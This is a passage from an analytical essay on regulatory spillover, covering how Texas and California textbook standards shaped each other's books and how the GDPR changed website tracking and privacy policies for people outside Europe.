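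The couple held no office, but a hearing that admitted only complaints suited them well. In 1981 they objected to 21 books and the committee rejected 10, The Texas Observer reported. The committee did not give its reasons, so the couple's part in those decisions is uncertain. They could also lose, as in 1985, when the board rejected a history book that Mel Gabler considered biased against the Republican Party, then reinstated it the next day after coverage in the local press, according to Education Week's *Texas Adopts Disputed Textbooks* (1985).

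Several biology books changed as one would expect after the 1974 rule. Time's *Putting Darwin Back in the Dock* reported that Silver Burdett's *Biology* cut its section on Darwin's life from 1,373 words in 1974 to 45 in 1977, and its discussion of the origins of life from 2,023 words to 322. Schafersman reports a one-third cut in *Modern Biology* between 1973 and 1977. Christianity Today found that one book's description of how the dinosaurs died out had been shortened from "slowly, over millions of years" to "slowly".

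Skoog attributed most of the decline to pressure from opponents of evolution. The publishers disagreed. Holt, which published *Modern Biology*, pointed out that the 1977 edition was 100 pages shorter, and its own analysis of four editions found only slight variation in the coverage of evolution. William Mayer, the former head of BSCS, told Heard that his books had needed the space for new material such as human genetics. Mayer estimated that textbooks ran 500 to 800 pages, so losing 100 would shorten one by at most a fifth. If Schafersman's figure is right, the coverage of evolution shrank by a larger proportion than that.

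Part of the decline in coverage of evolution would probably have happened without the Texas rule. BSCS openly favored teaching evolution, and it had less to gain than Holt from pleasing the Texas board, because its books sold best in the North and by 1982 none of them was on the Texas list for high schools. Yet Skoog found that its books also gave evolution less space than in the 1960s. The comparison is rough, because BSCS may have hoped to get back onto the list, and some Southern districts bought its books with their own money.

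Other buyers were pressing in the same direction. Most of the 22 adoption states were in the South, and creationists were active in many places. When Laidlaw Brothers removed the word "evolution" from *Experiences in Biology*, its director of publications said the company wanted to spare teachers "controversy from pressure groups". He did not mention Texas. The changes in the books are well documented, but Texas's share in causing them is much harder to determine.

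### New York and California push back

New York City found those changes in books offered to its own schools. In the summer of 1982 the city rejected three science books for their inadequate treatment of evolution, including Laidlaw's *Experiences in Biology*. If Laidlaw had a fuller version for customers outside the South, it would presumably have offered that one to New York. Philadelphia's schools also left the three books off their list. *Textbook Publishers Face Scientists and Educators* (Hughes, 1983) reports that at a workshop in July 1983, representatives of two of the three publishers announced that they were revising or supplementing their books to cover more evolution. So customers who noticed the change and refused to buy could get it reversed.

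California made a much larger demand. In September 1985 its board rejected every science series publishers had submitted for seventh and eighth grade, largely because the books covered evolution and human reproduction too thinly. Bill Honig, the state's head of education, told reporters that "we are establishing a policy for the rest of the country as well". California had about 11 percent of the national market. *State Board of Education Rejects New Science Books*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that publishers' representatives predicted the revised books would probably become the standard national text.

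Two months later, however, *California Requires More Revisions From 6 Textbook Publishers* (Bridgman, 1985) reported that one of the publishers, speaking anonymously, said his company and several others would have to produce one set of books for California and another for the rest of the nation. He is also the source of the figure of hundreds of thousands of dollars. That same month, Texas adopted two of the life science books that California had rejected. Texas and California, the two largest customers, now wanted different things from the same books, and a separate version for California had become worth its cost.

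California also got less than it had asked for. *California State Board Accepts 8 Modified Science-Text Series* (Fallon, 1986) reports that Holt, whose book had not listed evolution in its index, added a chapter, and Scott, Foresman added nine pages. But most publishers added only a few sentences or paragraphs, and scientists complained that the books were still too cautious about anything that might offend fundamentalists in states like Texas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Revised Texts Inadequate on Evolution, Scientists Say*, Kevin Padian, a paleontologist at Berkeley, objected to sentences saying that "many scientists believe" the earth was created billions of years ago.

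Schafersman had described that phrase three years earlier as the publishers' usual way of satisfying the Texas rule. Its appearance in books revised for California is probably the most direct evidence of spillover in the dispute, because it connects a known Texas demand with specific words in California's books. It isn't proof, because California had its own creationists and a state policy against "dogmatism" on controversial subjects.

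In *On Teaching and Textbook Publishing*, Woodward (1987) used California's experience to argue that a book made for the whole country has to be acceptable almost everywhere. No single state, even a dominant buyer, can therefore change it very much, in his view. When California tried to change how its schools taught mathematics, it first told publishers to cover ten new topics and later settled for three. Woodward concluded that a state that wanted something truly different would have to pay for its own books.

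In 1984 the Texas attorney general found the evolution rule unconstitutional, and the board dropped it. By 1990 the state's proclamation for biology required coverage of evolution, and the books of the early 1990s contained more of it than any since the late 1960s, according to Scott, in *Texas Textbook Adoptions*. Coverage fell after Texas imposed the rule and rose after Texas removed it, as we would expect if Texas influenced the books. That influence is hard to measure, though, because California's new requirements came at almost the same time, and Scott gives them much of the credit for the increase.

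Kenneth Miller, a biologist and co-author of one of the new books, watched the 1990 hearings. In *Evolution—by the (Text) Book* (Miller, 2010), he recalls persistent pressure from editors and sales staff to limit or play down evolution before state hearings. A competing book gained a paragraph on creation. Miller and his co-author, Joe Levine, refused, and Texas approved their book anyway, so the sales staff may have overestimated what the board would insist on. When the board wanted biology books to present the "strengths and weaknesses" of scientific theories in 2003, Miller and Levine put a new heading above an existing paragraph and left the paragraph unchanged.

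### Insiders and the dispute of 2010

Anyone can check the claims about evolution against old editions, but the broader claim that publishers wrote books for Texas and then sold them to everybody rests mostly on what people in the trade said. Gilbert Sewall, who ran an independent textbook-monitoring group, told Diegmueller (1995) in *Texas Debates ‘Open Market’ For Textbooks* that the country's leading American history books were chiefly those Texas had adopted in 1991. This is at least a claim about actual books, but Texas might have picked books that would have sold well anyway.

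The House Research Organization reported in 2002 that the big states' versions of textbooks were usually sold nationally. It inferred this from publishers' remarks about costs and named no book that was the same in Texas and elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, given that Texas, California and Florida together accounted for 30 percent of the market in 1998, according to the Center for Education Reform (2001), an advocacy group.

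In 2010 the argument moved to history. *Texas' Clout Over Textbooks Could Shift With Market* (Robelen, 2010) reported that April that the Texas board was rewriting its social studies standards for the first time since 1997 and had considered more than 300 amendments since January. A USA Today editorial warned that the board wanted "to Rewrite Your Textbooks", and a California state senator began drafting a bill to keep the Texas changes out of his state's schools.

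Jay Diskey, of the publishers' association, called the idea that Texas dominated the market an "urban myth". In The Texas Tribune's *The Textbook Myth*, he accepted that large states had once influenced the national editions. But he said publishers had been customizing their books since the mid-1990s, because states were writing their own standards and tests and printing several versions had become cheaper. David Anderson, an industry lobbyist who had worked for the Texas education agency, said publishers started with a core national narrative and edited it for each state. If something in the Texas book was controversial, he said, they would take it out for the Midwest.

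Diskey spoke for companies that hoped to sell their history books in other states. Pearson and McGraw-Hill declined to comment and referred reporters to him. The industry had also given other audiences a different answer. In 1995 the same association's lobbyist in Texas warned the state's senators that if a history book written to another state's criteria didn't fit the Texas curriculum, it might "not make economic sense" to redo it. He wanted Texas to make all its districts buy at the same time. In the 2002 report, publishers said separate versions were uneconomical, though according to Diskey they had started making them well before then.

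Lee Wilson, who ran a company selling materials for pupils with disabilities, told Robelen that developing a book for a big adoption in Texas or California could cost tens of millions of dollars. Almost every publisher then used that book as "the bones" of what it offered elsewhere, he said, modifying the text for other states but not rewriting it from the ground up. Diskey and Wilson agreed that publishers edited their books for different states, but disagreed about whether the original text was written for the whole country or for the largest buyers.

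That matters most for omissions, which an editor preparing a book for Ohio could easily overlook. The Texas board had voted down proposals to include the feminist Betty Friedan in its standards, and Anderson doubted that any Texas district would refuse a book over her absence. Districts in other states might not have missed her either.

Jeffrey Zaring, an official in Indiana's education department, told Robelen that publishers claimed to customize their books, but that every mathematics book his state had recently reviewed had some gap relative to the state's standards. He wasn't sure whether Texas had influenced Indiana's books.

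Nobody could have settled the argument in 2010 by looking at the books, because publishers had not written them yet. The state expected them in classrooms in the fall of 2013. Wesley Null, a curriculum specialist at Baylor University in Texas, suspected that the board's critics exaggerated its influence and that others understated it. He told Robelen that it was hard to be confident without carefully studying the textbooks. Researchers have since attempted to do so with statistical tests.

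## How much do the textbooks of large states still influence each other?

The most thorough study so far covers 261 textbooks that schools used between 1980 and 2022. Adukia and Harrison scanned 96 books from Texas public schools and 80 from California's. For comparison, they added 85 from three conservative Christian publishers, which sell to religious private schools and homeschooling parents. The books cover reading, science and social studies for third or fifth grade and contain about 16 million words in total.

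A program converted each book's text into a string of 300 numbers, so that books with similar content ended up with similar numbers. By this measure, Texas and California books were closer to each other in every decade than either were to the religious publishers' books, and some pairs were almost identical. Religious values, such as faith or religious freedom, appeared on 2.9 percent of pages in the Texas social studies books and 5.6 percent in the Californian ones, compared with 15.9 percent for the religious publishers. (Anyone who expected the Texas books to be the more religious of the two would have been wrong, at least for these grades.)

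Two states can have similar books without either influencing the other, because their officials may want much the same things from a third-grade reader. But Adukia and Harrison think publishers are a large part of why Texas and California have similar books, since mostly the same companies supply both states. Between 2002 and 2022, companies that at some point had books on both states' lists accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the Texas list in any given year and 90 to 100 percent of California's.

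### What goes into the national edition

In Adukia and Harrison's framework, each state requires some topics and bans others, either formally or in effect. The edition a publisher sells in a state must contain everything the state requires and nothing it bans. The publisher starts from a national edition and can adapt it for a state at a customization cost F.

If F is high, the publisher will prefer to write a topic once, in the national edition, over adding it for one state after another. The national edition will then contain at least those topics that some state requires and no state bans. If R is the set of topics a state requires and B the set it bans, the national edition A satisfies

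A ⊇ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ R₃ …) ∖ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ B₃ …)

The symbol ⊇ means "contains at least". The right-hand side is the set of everything that at least one state requires and no state bans, which Adukia and Harrison call the "safe union".

Suppose a publisher sells a history book in three states, North, South and West, and its national edition combines only the material from their editions that is unlikely to draw objections.

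| State | Requires | Bans | What its pupils read about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | Railroads, the labor movement | Nothing | Railroads, the Bible's influence on the founders, the Constitution, the labor movement |
| South | The Bible's influence on the founders | The labor movement | Railroads, the Bible's influence on the founders, the Constitution |
| West | The Constitution | Nothing | Railroads, the Bible's influence on the founders, the Constitution |

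West asked only for the Constitution, but its pupils also read about railroads because North requires them, and about the Bible because South does. They don't read about the labor movement because another state bans it, although West has no objection to it. North gets its chapter on the labor movement in a special edition. So a requirement reaches other states only if none of them bans the topic, while a ban affects every state that doesn't require the topic.

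The formula leaves out how many states are on each side. If ten states required coverage of the labor movement and only South banned it, the publisher would do better to keep the topic in the national edition and make one special edition for South than to leave it out and make ten. In the table, one state is on each side, so the publisher needs one special edition either way. West will get whichever version it is less likely to complain about, probably the one without the chapter, since omissions are harder to notice.

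A publisher also pays F once for a whole edition, not for each topic in it, so one that already prints a Texas edition has little reason to put further Texas requirements into the national book. This may be why people in the trade who remembered the 1980s disagreed so much about Texas with people who described the market of 2010.

### Counting new words

To test the framework, Adukia and Harrison chose one state's revised standards in each subject and counted the new words from those standards in both states' books. The revisions added about 550 words for reading (such as "autobiography" and "palindromes"), 800 for science ("reservoirs", "digital") and 250 for social studies ("abolitionist", "capitalism"). The table shows how much more often these words appeared after each state had adopted new books, and the resulting spillover ratios.

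| Subject | Increase per 1,000 words, revising state | Increase per 1,000 words, other state | Spillover ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 10.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Science | 24.4 | 2.6 | 0.11 |
| Social studies | 4.2 | 2.7 | 0.64 |
| All subjects | 16.0 | 2.3 | 0.14 |

The books average about 180 words per page, so an increase of 16 per 1,000 in the revising state means about three more of the new words on every page. About 14 percent of that change spilled over to the other state, which means one more of these words on every second or third page.

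The overall ratio is fairly precise. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, it probably lies between 0.04 and 0.25. For social studies, the subject we most want to know about, the same calculation gives a range from almost no spillover to complete spillover. Adukia and Harrison report detecting no spillover in science, but their estimate there was about as large as the one for social studies and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

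Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because all of the changes resulted from only three decisions by state officials. The published margins of error don't account for this, though they do account for the same textbook appearing in the data for several years.

The direction of the influence is also unclear. Adukia and Harrison don't say in their text which state revised its standards in each subject, but they mention in a footnote that they observed no changes in California's standards. That would make Texas the revising state every time, and the ratio would measure only Texas's influence on California. The reading results fit this, because "palindromes" is also on a list of topics that appeared only in Texas books. But to explain the missing spillover in science, they point out that California adopted the Next Generation Science Standards, which many states share, in 2013, and that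 Texas did not. This is hard to reconcile with the footnote.

**National trends.** The calculation includes no third state for comparison and doesn't adjust for the year in which schools used a book, so it counts any nationwide change in vocabulary as spillover. "Digital," for example, would surely have become more common in science books whatever either state did. If the new words as a group would have increased by 1 per 1,000 anyway, the demand accounts for an increase of 15 in the revising state and 1.3 in the other, and the ratio falls from 0.14 to 0.09. If they would have increased by 2.3 anyway, the estimated spillover is zero.

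The placebo test deals with part of this problem. Adukia and Harrison repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time replacing the real word list with a random list of the same length from the revising state's standards for other subjects. If textbooks were using more of the language of standards in general, the random lists should have produced similar increases. The real spillover was larger than the placebo benchmark for reading, for social studies and for all subjects together, but it stood out less clearly in science. Removing any single word from the real lists barely changed the results.

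The random lists can't rule out a trend within one subject, though. If historians across the country had begun to write more about abolitionists, the word "abolitionist" would have become more common in social studies books everywhere, and a list of words from the science standards would not have shown this. Comparing publishers that sold in both states with publishers that sold in only one would be a better check, but few of the Californian books came from publishers that Texas had never adopted.

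The ratio for words like "palindromes" also probably doesn't carry over to contested values. A teacher in California might well object to a passage on American exceptionalism but would probably not object to the word "palindromes". For contested additions, 0.14 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The test provides no estimate for omissions because it counts only words that a state added to its standards.

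### A topic missing from both states' books

Adukia and Harrison looked at the effect of a possible ban in one case, the history of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender Americans. Texas never formally banned the subject from history books, but in 1991 it began requiring certain educational materials on HIV and AIDS to state that homosexual conduct was "not an acceptable lifestyle and is a criminal offense". The wording is still in Texas law, although the Supreme Court struck down the offense in 2003. Publishers could reasonably have concluded that the subject was unwelcome in Texas.

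The Texas books in the sample contained no passages on the contributions of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender Americans. California's books did not either until the state passed a law in 2011 requiring social studies classes to cover those contributions. A third-grade book then included a section called "California Heroes", which introduced the politician Harvey Milk, the activist Chaz Bono and the tennis player Billie Jean King.

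The framework predicts this pattern. Before 2011 California, like West, had neither a ban nor a requirement, and its books lacked the topic. After 2011 California, like North, had a requirement, and its books included a special section that the publisher had clearly written for the state. The requirement had no effect on the Texas books.

The years before 2011 are harder to interpret. Texas may have kept the subject out of California's books, but publishers may also have thought eight-year-olds too young for it, or expected complaints from Californian parents. Some complaints did come later. In 2023 the school board of Temecula, in Southern California, rejected a state-approved social studies program because of objections connected with Milk, though it later adopted revised materials under pressure from the state. If books from publishers that had no business in Texas also ignored the subject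 before 2011, Texas probably wasn't the cause. There is also very little evidence, since Adukia and Harrison found only two pages on the subject among more than 88,000, one of them in a book from a religious publisher.

### Hundreds of differences in eight books

In January 2020, The New York Times' *Two States. Eight Textbooks. Two American Stories* gave the impression that textbooks in California and Texas differed substantially. It compared eight American history books used in the two states and found hundreds of differences between the state editions, even though they had the same publisher and credited the same authors. The California edition of one book had a note beside the Second Amendment explaining that court rulings had allowed some regulation of guns, while the Texas edition had a blank space there.

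Part of the disagreement arises because the comparisons measured different things. Suppose a history book has 300,000 words, and 100 passages of 50 words each differ between the editions for two states. That would give a reporter enough contrasts for a long article, even though a program that compared the whole books would show that more than 98 percent of the text was the same.

The Times also examined books for eighth and eleventh grade, while Adukia and Harrison examined books for third and fifth. Books for older pupils have more room for gun rights and other subjects that adults argue about. Some of these subjects hardly come up in the elementary books. For instance, fewer than 100 pages in each of the three collections dealt with evolution.

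When Adukia and Harrison read those pages themselves, they found the kind of difference the Times had reported. The California pages mentioned Charles Darwin and the Big Bang. The Texas pages mentioned neither, though they covered natural selection, adaptation and an earth millions of years old. A statistical comparison found no significant difference between the states, probably because there were so few pages. So a close reading can find a politically important difference between books that are almost the same on average.

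The two studies also agree fairly well about spillover. If only about a seventh of a change in one state reaches the other state's books, most of what each state demands must appear only in its own edition, and the Times found many such passages. The newspaper traced the publishers' adaptations to state standards, state laws and feedback. But because it compared the books at a single point in time, it could not tell whether the text the editions shared had changed years earlier to satisfy one of the states. If a publisher had dropped a subject from both editions because of Texas, the comparison would not have shown it.

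Climate change may be such a subject. Stanford University's *What do history textbooks teach teens about climate change?* (2023) reports on a study of the most popular American history books in California and Texas. The books differed between the states on race, gender and immigration, but their treatment of climate change was surprisingly similar and commonly misrepresented the scientific consensus. California's government almost certainly did not want this. Texas may have been responsible, but it is at least as likely that officials in both states paid little attention to climate coverage in history books, and that publishers used their national text in both editions.

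### The Texas standards of 2026

New Texas standards could provide better evidence. The Texas State Board of Education (2026) announced on June 26 that it had adopted social studies standards for kindergarten through eighth grade, in which pupils learn history in chronological order. The board added the high school courses on September 4 (Cave, 2026, *SBOE gives final approval to controversial social studies standards*). Elementary schools will start using the standards in the 2030-31 school year, and high schools will start no earlier than 2033-34.

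Texas's new social studies standards emphasize the Bible's influence on American law and government. Third graders will learn how the Ten Commandments influenced American ideas of right and wrong, and sixth graders will compare Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, with Moses. The high school standards describe early Islamic military campaigns against Jewish and Christian groups as "brutal." *Texas education board approves controversial new social studies curriculum* (Lodhia, 2026) quotes board member Will Hickman, who objected that the board had not described any other wars that way.

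Both critics and supporters of the Texas standards expect them to have effects outside the state. Mark Chancey, a critic who studies religion at Southern Methodist University, told an education reporter before the June vote, "Traditionally, what happens in Texas affects material that ends up in textbooks." He also thought the standards would provide a model for people with the same ideology in other states. Mandy Drogin of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that campaigned for the standards, said many states were watching and she hoped they would follow. Both remarks appear in Schwartz's *Why Texas’ Fight Over Social Studies Standards Has National Consequences* (2026).

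These predictions concern two different processes. If Oklahoma's officials copy the Texas standards, Oklahoma's books will change because Oklahoma asked for the change. A publisher that puts the Texas material into books for Illinois would be changing them without a request from Illinois. Drogin was talking about states copying standards, and Chancey about both processes.

Publishers probably won't spread the new material for the lower grades to other states. Most American schools return to the same periods of history several times as pupils get older. Texas will instead cover everything up to the year 500 in third grade, 500 to 1500 in fourth and 1500 to 1800 in fifth, and so on up to a final course on Texas and the United States in eighth. A fourth-grade book about the Middle Ages would be of little use to a state that teaches something else that year, so the publisher would need a separate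 version for Texas even if nobody objected to the content.

South Dakota has already had this problem. Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association, which opposed the Texas standards, told Schwartz that South Dakota's new standards were structured unlike any other state's. The state could get suitable materials only by paying a company to produce them, and it gave the contract to Studies Weekly.

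Texas may not even need the national publishers. Guhlin (2026), in *School District State-Mandated Text Will Impact District Costs*, summarizes a news report that the state is paying a Florida company, MGT Solutions, $67 million to develop its own materials for reading, social studies and other subjects. Hundreds of public schools already use the state's reading and mathematics materials, as Edison (2026), in *Errors in Texas-developed learning materials will cost millions*, reports. Texas has 11 percent of the country's public school pupils, by the figure in Phelps Dunbar's *Texas’ New Religious Reading Requirements* (2026). But a publisher has little reason to please a state whose schools get their books from somewhere else. By taking control of its own textbooks, Texas could lose much of its influence over everyone else's. (The state's first attempt has not gone smoothly. It plans to spend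 over $8 million on correcting more than 4,000 errors.)

Spillover is more plausible in high school, where Texas will still teach American history, government, world history and world geography as separate courses. A publisher could sell much the same book for these courses in other states. It would probably leave out the word "brutal", since buyers elsewhere would be looking for that kind of wording. In 2010, after the earlier dispute over the Texas standards, market analyst Kathy Mickey told The EDU Ledger that many states would ask whether a book "was the book that went to Texas". These buyers can find an unwanted adjective fairly easily, but they are less likely to notice that a section on the Progressive Era has become shorter. Historians have already complained that the new standards play down that period's reforms.

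A researcher measuring the effect should therefore count what disappears as well as what is added. One word list could contain neutral terms that are new in the Texas standards, and a second could contain new terms that are contested, such as "Ten Commandments". A third could contain people and events that the old standards required and the new ones leave out. If the argument above is right, the neutral terms and the omissions will spread further than the contested additions.

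The best places to look for this influence are states that neither keep an approved list nor copy the Texas standards. Illinois and Arizona let districts choose their books, so a change there would be unlikely to come from a state board. Arkansas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Utah would be poor choices because they have already moved to bring Christian teaching into their classrooms. Researchers could use books from publishers that sell nothing in Texas to estimate the national trend, an estimate the earlier study lacked. They would need copies of the books that schools in all these states use now, before any publisher starts rewriting them for 2030.

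## Do European rules change products for people outside Europe?

A publisher that wants to please only Texas has to print a second book, but a website can look up where a visitor is and send a different page, so a separate version should be much cheaper online. Yet many writers on European regulation expect internet companies to apply the European Union's rules to everyone. The best evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on May 25, 2018, because researchers have measured how websites treated visitors the law doesn't protect.

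### From California to Brussels

The political scientist Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that free trade often strengthens health, safety and environmental standards, contrary to the usual view that it undermines them. The spread of strict standards from a large market became known as the "California effect", after California's limits on car emissions, which were stricter than those of other states.

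In Vogel's account, carmakers that had to meet a strict standard in one place had a reason to lobby for it in others, where it would also burden their competitors. Buyers in those places then get cleaner cars because their own government has changed its rules, much as Oklahoma's schoolbooks would change if Oklahoma copied the Texas standards. Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) that Vogel didn't make the more popular claim, that carmakers build every car to California's standard because two production lines would cost too much.

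The evidence for this kind of copying is mixed. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined how much American states made companies spend on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found that California played at best a minor role. But *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* presents evidence that developing countries raise their emission standards when they export cars and parts to countries with stricter ones.

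*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the European Union could change products worldwide without other countries copying its rules. In Frankenreiter's summary, this requires five conditions. The market must be large, and its government must be able to write and enforce detailed rules. The rules must be stricter than other countries'. They must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, so that a company can't escape them by relocating. Finally, the product must be indivisible, meaning the company can't make a separate version for Europe, or can't do so cheaply.

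The last condition corresponds to the customization cost F in the earlier worked example, which would be infinite if nobody could technically split the product into separate versions for different markets. If splitting is possible but expensive, Bradford expects a company to follow one standard when the savings from doing so "exceed the costs of forgoing lower production costs in less regulated markets". The other four conditions help determine whether a company follows European rules at all, but customers elsewhere are affected only if the product is hard to split.

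A website that satisfies the strictest privacy law will usually satisfy the laxer ones too, so one version can be legal everywhere. Many demands about values lack this property. Frankenreiter notes that two governments' standards can be mutually exclusive. If one government wanted an AI model to endorse a territorial claim and another wanted it to reject the claim, no single answer would satisfy both, so the developer would have to make two versions or disappoint one government.

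### What websites did in the summer of 2018

When someone opens a web page, their browser often contacts other companies' servers to fetch advertisements, count visitors or load a video. These companies can use the connection to collect data about the visitor. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues counted such third-party connections on 110,706 websites, from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. The average site had about 15.

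The GDPR gave websites a strong reason to cut back. Before it, maximum fines for privacy violations ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A company that earned 3 percent of its revenue in Europe could therefore be fined more than it earned there in a year. A website could also be liable for what its third parties did with the data.

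The GDPR applies if either the website or the visitor is in the EU. Peukert and colleagues therefore divided the sites into four groups and estimated how much the number of connections changed immediately after the law took effect. The last column covers only third parties that placed a cookie, a small file that lets them recognize the same browser later.

| Website's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All third parties | Third parties with cookies |
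| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row is the spillover. Divided by the top row, it gives a ratio of 0.29 for all third parties and 0.30 for those with cookies, about twice the ratio for new words in Texas and California textbooks. The absolute effect was small, since a 2.2 percent drop from 15 connections is one fewer connection for every three sites.

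In an early version of the study, summarized on the economics website VoxEU, the reductions were 8.1 percent for European sites and 2.4 percent for others. The researchers had sorted sites only by whether their address ended in a European code such as ".de", so a Paris company with a ".com" address would have counted as non-European even though the GDPR applied to it. For the published paper, they also used company headquarters, domain registrations, languages and traffic figures. The results hardly differed, so misclassified sites probably didn't cause the spillover.

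The ratio may still be too high. The main data came from servers in California, so the 7.6 percent is the change an American visitor would have seen on European sites. If some of those sites removed more trackers for Europeans, the true change inside the EU was larger and the ratio smaller. As a check, Peukert and colleagues used data from a browser add-on with American and European users, and found that sites contacted fewer third parties for both groups.

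The reduction outside the law's reach did not last long. According to the early version, the number of connections on non-European sites would return to its old level after four months, compared with 22 months for European sites. The published paper reports that by mid-November 2018, sites outside the law had far more connections than just before it took effect. The number had been growing for years, though, so it might have been higher still without the GDPR. Third-party cookies on these sites also returned to their earlier level by October. They then declined on all four kinds of sites, around the time Safari and Firefox began to block them.

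It is also unclear why sites the GDPR didn't cover changed. Their owners may have wanted to avoid maintaining two versions. But in 2018 nobody knew exactly how far the law reached, and a cautious American company might have removed some trackers in case the law applied to it. The rebound fits this kind of caution well, since European authorities published guidance over the following months and companies could see what their competitors were doing. A company that had changed its site to save the cost of a second version would have had less reason to change it back.

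Peukert and colleagues avoid strong causal claims because they had no group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected. But they found no significant change on piracy sites, which already operate in a legal gray area and whose operators are unlikely to worry about European privacy law. They also considered the March 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained Facebook users' data, as another possible cause. Connections to Facebook fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal.

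*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) finds less influence outside Europe, concluding that the law mainly affected European users on European sites. It uses American visitors to non-European sites as the comparison group, so any spillover to them would make the law's effect look too small, as in the studies of gun laws.

### What companies promised Americans

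The GDPR also gives people rights, such as the right to see the data a company holds about them or have it erased. Frankenreiter examined whether American companies extended these rights to Americans, using weekly copies of 693 websites' privacy policies from November 2017 to October 2019. The sample included 357 popular sites run from outside the EU, most of them American, and the copies of their policies were the versions shown to visitors in the United States.

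Many of these policies changed when the GDPR took effect. In the two weeks around May 25, 2018, they gained almost 20 percent new text on average. The new text did not always give Americans new rights. Pinterest's American policy, for example, listed the GDPR's rights in full but introduced them with "If you're an EEA user", which limited them to people in the EU and a few neighboring countries.

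Frankenreiter therefore had 150 of the American sites' policies checked by hand against nine of the GDPR's requirements. In October 2018, the policies met an average of 2.98 requirements for European customers and 1.23 for Americans. They met more than half of the nine for Europeans on 52 sites, but for Americans on only 10. These averages don't measure how much the policies changed, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a spillover ratio. But if the policies treated both groups alike before the law, the ratio was at most 0.41, and it was lower if Americans already had some of these rights.

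Of the 150 American services in Frankenreiter's study, 58 treated Europeans better, and many of the rest offered little to anyone. Frankenreiter's conclusion that most services favored Europeans is true only of those that strengthened their policies.

A company could treat Americans better than its privacy policy promises, but the privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed thought it very unlikely that companies would give Americans rights that their policies reserved for Europeans.

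Google and Facebook, which people often cite as proof of the Brussels effect, were exceptions. Both gave users everywhere essentially the same new policy, but fewer than a fifth of the 357 American policies changed as much as theirs did. Amazon rewrote its policies for Britain and Germany but not for the United States. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, also posted a new policy on its German site without changing the American version.

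Frankenreiter then tested whether the cost of separate versions explained which sites extended the rights to Americans. If it did, smaller sites and sites with a larger share of European visitors should have been more likely to extend them, as in the earlier worked example.

Among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies for anyone, larger sites were more likely to apply the stronger policies to Americans, while the share of European visitors made no significant difference. Neither result matched the predictions. The estimated probability of including Americans was about 24 percent for an online shop with 22 million visits a month, about 40 percent for one with 113 million, and 81 percent for a dating or pornography site with 22 million. These estimates are rough because the sample was so small.

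A dating site's customers probably care a lot about privacy, so the site may gain business by offering everyone strong privacy rights. In the worked example's terms, k would be negative, because other customers would spend more after the change. Large companies may also have hoped to persuade American politicians that the country didn't need its own privacy law. Both are reasons to extend a popular protection, but they would not apply to values that many of the other customers dislike.

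A company that extends rights to users outside Europe can later withdraw them. In April 2018, Airbnb told all users in its American policy that they could ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019, it limited this right to users "in certain jurisdictions".

### One company, two answers

Facebook's 2018 privacy changes only partly extended to users outside Europe. In April it announced new protections for everyone, "no matter where you live", and its new policy did apply worldwide. Facebook also promised to use face recognition only if a user turned it on. It kept that promise in the EU but turned the feature on automatically for many Americans. The American government later cited this in a case that Facebook settled for $5 billion.

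The difference makes sense if Facebook was weighing costs. A single policy text was convenient, and showing it to everyone cost little. Leaving face recognition off until users turned it on would have meant losing most of the people who never change their settings. Facebook already had to build the European version, so a different default for Americans can't have cost much more.

### The same websites from ten countries

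*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) examines these differences as of January 2025, more than six years after the GDPR took effect. Computers in ten countries visited the same 525 popular ".com" sites, stayed on each page for 60 seconds without clicking on anything, and recorded connections to known trackers. The main results cover the 420 sites that loaded in all ten countries.

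Websites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when visited from Germany and Spain, 50.5 percent fewer than the 9.7 they made when visited from eight countries outside the EU. The average was highest in Los Angeles, at 11.7. The websites were the same everywhere, so companies were clearly able to treat visitors differently by location, and often did.

A spillover ratio can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many tracker connections the sites would have made without European law. If visitors everywhere would have encountered 9.7 connections, there was no spillover. If they would have encountered 11, the law removed 6.2 in Europe and 1.3 elsewhere, a ratio of 0.21. Some of the other countries also have privacy laws, which may have reduced tracking there.

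Yu and colleagues found more evidence of European influence in consent banners, which ask visitors to accept cookies. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28 percent) showed a banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none in any country, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. The researchers call this a "moderate Brussels effect", but describe the law mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people inside the EU.

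Even 28 percent is probably too high as a measure of Europe's influence, because Brazil, South Korea and India also require consent, and some sites may have shown banners there to comply with local law. But sites following each country's own rules would not have singled out Germany and Spain so often. A banner also doesn't guarantee the protection it brings in Europe, since sites elsewhere may be less likely to wait for an answer before tracking visitors. On a sample of 36 sites, a visitor in Germany who ignored the banner met 48.5 percent fewer trackers than one who accepted it, compared with only 21.1 percent fewer in the United States.

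Specialized companies have also made it cheaper to treat visitors differently by location. On almost a quarter of the visits, the site contacted a location service run by OneTrust, which sells consent banners. A website that buys such a tool doesn't need its own system for telling Europeans from Americans, and the supplier spreads the cost of developing one over all its customers. This can make a separate version much cheaper even for small companies, so some of the spillover of 2018 might not happen today.

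### Why the results differ

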